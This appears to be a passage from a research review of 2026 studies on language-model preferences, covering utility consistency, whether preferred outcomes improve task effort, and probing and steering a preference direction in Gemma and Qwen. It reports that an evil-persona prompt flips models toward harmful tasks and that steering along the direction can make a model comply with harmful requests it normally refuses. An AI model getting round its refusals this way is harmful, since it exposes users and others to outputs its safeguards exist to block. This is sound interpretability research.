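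Consistency may also depend on what researchers ask for. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numerical judgements, such as how much a person would pay for an item. If the answers were consistent, the difference between the prices of two items would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The judgements were about people's preferences, so they do not directly contradict the claim about models' own values.

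### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility measurements with seven newer models and confirmed the consistency. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then tested whether the same utilities affected anything else.

Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know the outcomes compared an entry written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome. The entry for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

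The models could have done better, since adding a plea for a strong performance produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, and the effect was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations. Outcomes could matter too. Entries that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated outcome. The null result is therefore hard to explain by judges missing differences in quality or by models ignoring the sponsor.

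Zhou and Ackerman conclude that consistent choices are not evidence of motivation in other contexts. This seems right for effort on writing tasks, although a model might have a preference and still not treat an imaginary sponsor's promise as a reason to write better. They also cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

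### Changing a preference from inside

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, intervened directly on the activations. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method. A linear probe predicted the utilities of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. It did better than a probe trained on a separate network that encodes the content of text, so the content of the task descriptions probably does not fully explain the first probe's success.

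The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. In Gemma, the researchers added this direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability of choosing the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the change. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

The direction also tracked changes of persona. Under Gemma's normal persona, the probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but under a prompt for an evil persona it scored the harmful ones higher. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the normal ones, yet the probe trained on the normal persona predicted them weakly, with a positive correlation of 0.24. Adding the same vector also changed the other personas' choices.

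These results meet the provisional definition of an internal representation much better than a fitted utility function does, because the activations carry information about the preference and changing them changes the choice. But the direction may represent something broader than a preference between tasks, since it also separates true statements from false ones, and steering along it can make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The results also do not show that Gemma is an optimiser in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The prompt supplied both options, and the experiment did not test whether the same direction guides a search through plans that the model devises itself.
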